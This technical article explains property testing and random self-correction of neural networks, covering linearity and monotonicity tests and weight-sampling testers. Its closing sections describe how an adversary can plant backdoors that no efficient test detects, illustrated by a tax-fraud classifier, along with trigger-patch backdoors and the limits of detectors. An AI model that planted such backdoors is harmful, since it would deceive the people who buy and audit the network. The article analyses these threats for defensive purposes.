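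All of these counts are for distance measured on uniformly random strings. If the inputs come from an unknown distribution, the number of queries grows exponentially with n. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (*Testable Testing*, 2026) point out that checking whether inputs are uniform also takes exponentially many samples. They therefore allow a tester to abstain when its inputs don't look uniform. This helps greatly with some properties. For example, the number of queries needed to test whether a function is an "and" of some inputs and negated inputs no longer depends on n. For monotonicity, the number still grows exponentially in about n^{1/4}.

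### Nearly monotone is not enough

The function of 20 binary inputs that returns 1 if any input is 1 is monotone. If we change its value on the all-ones string to 0, the altered function differs from a monotone function on only one of the 1,048,576 input strings. The corner rule bounds a monotone function by its values at the lowest and highest corners, here the all-zeros and all-ones strings. The altered function is 0 at both corners, so applying the rule gives the conclusion that it is 0 everywhere, but it is 1 on every other string.

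The edge test is unlikely to prevent this mistake. The function falls on only 20 of about 10.5 million pairs, the ones that include the all-ones string, so 20,000 random pairs will include one less than 4 per cent of the time. A property tester is also allowed to accept the function, because it is so close to monotone.

In this example, comparing the corner with its 20 neighbours would reveal the fault. But if the function also returned 0 on those neighbours, the comparison would not reveal it, and the function would still be within 0.002 per cent of monotone.

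### Correcting a nearly linear function

Linearity is different because the values of a linear function at random inputs determine its value at any chosen input. A function from n bits to one bit is linear if it adds up some fixed subset of its input bits modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test draws random strings x and y and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). According to *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019), the number of queries is proportional to 1/ε and does not depend on the number of inputs, and the test also works for functions between other finite groups. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) recommend it as the result to remember for readers who will remember only one about property testing.

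A function that passes may still be wrong on some inputs, but we can correct it. Suppose f agrees with a linear function g on all but a fraction ε of the strings. To find g(x), choose a random string r and compute

f(x + r) − f(r).

Since r is uniformly random, x + r is too, whatever x is. Each of the two outputs is therefore wrong with probability at most ε, so both are right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. When both are right, the result is g(x + r) − g(r) = g(x). If ε is 0.01, one attempt is right at least 98 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven attempts is wrong less than three times in 100 million. This holds for every x, including those where f is wrong.

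This correction repairs even the single-picture fault from the beginning, which random tests would almost certainly miss. If the rest of the network is linear, the corrected answer at the faulty picture p is wrong only when r is the blank picture or p itself, two of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible choices.

The correction also restores the argument that n tests identify a linear map. Running the corrected network on the 784 unit vectors identifies the linear function g, except with a tiny probability of error. The remaining doubt is whether f is close to linear, and the random checks can make that doubt small. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves that if at most a fraction ε of pairs violate the equation, then for every x, at least about 1 − 4ε of the choices of r give the same answer. After 3,000 random checks with no violations, we can be 95 per cent confident that this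 fraction is at least about 99.6 per cent.

*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes the test and correction as a pair, and the user can set the confidence of both. The guarantee applies to the pair, not to the network alone. Eleven attempts require running the network 22 times for each answer.

### Which other properties allow a repair

The correction works because it replaces a question about x with questions about random inputs whose distribution doesn't depend on x. Few other assumptions allow this replacement.

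If the correct answer doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, we can run the network on random reorderings of x and take the most common answer. This fixes errors that affect only a few orderings. But a sequence of four tokens has at most 24 orderings, so if the network is wrong on every ordering of 17, 50, 23, 8, the most common answer is still wrong. Those 24 orderings make up only about one in 700,000 of the possible sequences, so random tests will probably miss them.

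Monotonicity helps even less. For the function "at least six of the ten inputs are 1", changing the output on one string with exactly six ones leaves the function monotone, so the other outputs don't determine the right answer on that string. Repairing a function to make it monotone wouldn't by itself make it correct. *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (2026) mentions earlier work on such repairs and their limitations.

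*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extends the correction to networks that predict real numbers, when the correct answers are close to a linear function. The original formula fails here because the inputs lie in a bounded region, and x + r may fall outside it. The new method instead draws two random points on a straight line with x, each uniformly distributed over the region. It then extends the line through the network's outputs at those points to predict the answer at x. Repeating this and taking the median of the predictions removes the effect of occasional wrong outputs.

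The number of repetitions doesn't depend on the number of input variables n, but the method magnifies small errors. It guarantees answers within δ only if the network is within δ/(20n) of the linear function on most inputs. For 784 variables and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.000006. A version for polynomials of degree d magnifies errors by a factor that grows like (nd²)ᵈ.

This method assumes that the correct answers are nearly linear, and the user has to know that this is true. The network only has to be accurate on most inputs, which random tests can establish. Goldwasser and colleagues also correct networks for some Boolean tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, by recovering the main components of the function and re-estimating their sizes from fresh data.

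### Sampling weights instead of inputs

In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler instead read a random sample of the network's weights. Their basic network has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, a hidden layer of m ReLUs, and weights between −1 and 1. It outputs 1 if its final sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A network is (ε, δ)-far from computing a function if it still gets more than a fraction δ of the inputs wrong after any change to a fraction ε of the weights in each layer.

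To test for the constant function 0, the tester picks some input units and hidden units at random and reads only the weights that connect them. It then checks whether this small network ever outputs 1, with an allowance for sampling error. This works because a network far from computing 0 has some input with a very large final sum, and a random part of the network preserves this value well enough for the tester to detect it. Some networks that the tester rejects would pass tests on random inputs unless the number of tests was exponential in n.

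The number of weights the tester reads doesn't depend on the size of the network. It is proportional to ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶, where λ is the permitted probability of error. For ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, this is about 28 million before multiplying by a constant, so the tester saves work only on networks with far more weights than that. With more layers, the count grows even faster as ε shrinks. For two hidden layers, it includes a factor of 1/ε¹⁶, which is 10¹⁶ for ε = 0.1.

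Czumaj and Sohler also prove that a tester that never rejects a correct network must read a number of weights at least proportional to m. If it reads fewer, some choice of the unread weights would always make the network compute 0.

If the input vectors come from an unknown distribution, the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to n. The simplest version of the proof groups the input nodes into secret pairs. In one family of networks, all the weights are independent. In the other, the two nodes in a pair have identical weights to half of the hidden units, and the distribution produces only vectors where both nodes of one pair are 1. The tester can't distinguish the families until it happens to examine both nodes of a pair, which takes about √n queries. Larger groups raise the bound towards n.

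Their result for monotonicity is less useful than it sounds. They prove that every network of this kind is close to computing either the constant 0 or the function that returns 1 if any input is 1. Both functions are monotone, so a valid tester for monotonicity can accept every network without reading anything. With 784 inputs and δ = 0.01, this applies once ε reaches about 0.2. A pass then means only that changing up to a fifth of the weights would make the network nearly monotone, which doesn't justify using the corner rule.

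### An adversary who knows the tests

An adversary who knows a fixed list of tests can add the ReLU node that causes the single-picture fault and choose a picture that isn't on the list. Keeping the list secret helps little. A sufficient test set doesn't have this weakness if the network's design guarantees the assumption. For example, no faulty comparator network will pass a test on all the binary strings, even if everyone knows the tests in advance.

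An inspector who reads the weights could spot the extra node, because the picture can be read from its weights. But Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that in some cases an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. According to their paper, telling the altered network from an honestly trained one would require breaking standard cryptography.

In one example, a tax authority buys a network to flag fraudulent returns. The network is 90 per cent accurate, but every fraudulent return can be approved if some small change is made to it, such as writing the address differently. Only the supplier knows how to find the change.

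Such a backdoor also limits certification. Suppose an efficient program could prove that honestly trained networks of this kind are stable under small changes. It could not prove this for the altered networks, because they are not stable. Its answers would then distinguish honest networks from altered ones, which the cryptographic result rules out.

Goldwasser and colleagues originally developed their corrections to remove backdoors without having to detect them. The attacker may choose the input x, but the correction runs the network only at random points across the whole domain, where the network is usually right. Randomised smoothing, a more common defence, combines the network's answers at many points near x, so it fails against this attacker, who can corrupt all of those answers without noticeably reducing the network's accuracy. But the corrections work only when the correct answers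 have a suitable structure, and nobody has shown that the correct answers for tax fraud have it.

Wurm studies a simpler kind of backdoor, in which a fixed patch of pixel values, called a trigger, forces the network to give the same answer whatever the rest of the image shows. Each pixel in the patch takes one of finitely many values. Finding a trigger is harder, in the worst case, than certifying that a network is stable. A single bad input proves that a network is unstable, but checking a proposed trigger requires proving that it works on every image, which is itself a verification problem.

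Deciding whether such a trigger exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level above stability certification, which is co-NP-complete. So unless a widely believed conjecture about these levels is false, no method can solve every case with a polynomial number of calls to a stability verifier. A 3-by-3 patch at a fixed place in a black-and-white image has only 512 possible triggers, so a verifier can check them one by one, but with 256 grey levels there are about 4.7 × 10²¹, too many to check this way.

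Wurm's classification and the cryptographic result are independent. The cryptographic result concerns one construction and relies on unproved cryptographic assumptions. Wurm's classification needs no such assumptions, but it describes the worst case, and many networks may be easy to check.

Many practical detectors search for triggers by letting the pixel values vary continuously, which Wurm shows can produce false alarms. In one small example, a network with a single input u computes a value that is 1 when u is 0 or 1, but 0 when u is 1/2. The network gives the attacker's target answer only if this value is below 1/2. Neither permitted pixel value, 0 or 1, is a trigger, but a continuous search finds one at 1/2. Wurm suggests that this may be why such detectors sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. It is an open question whether the continuous version of the problem is equally hard.
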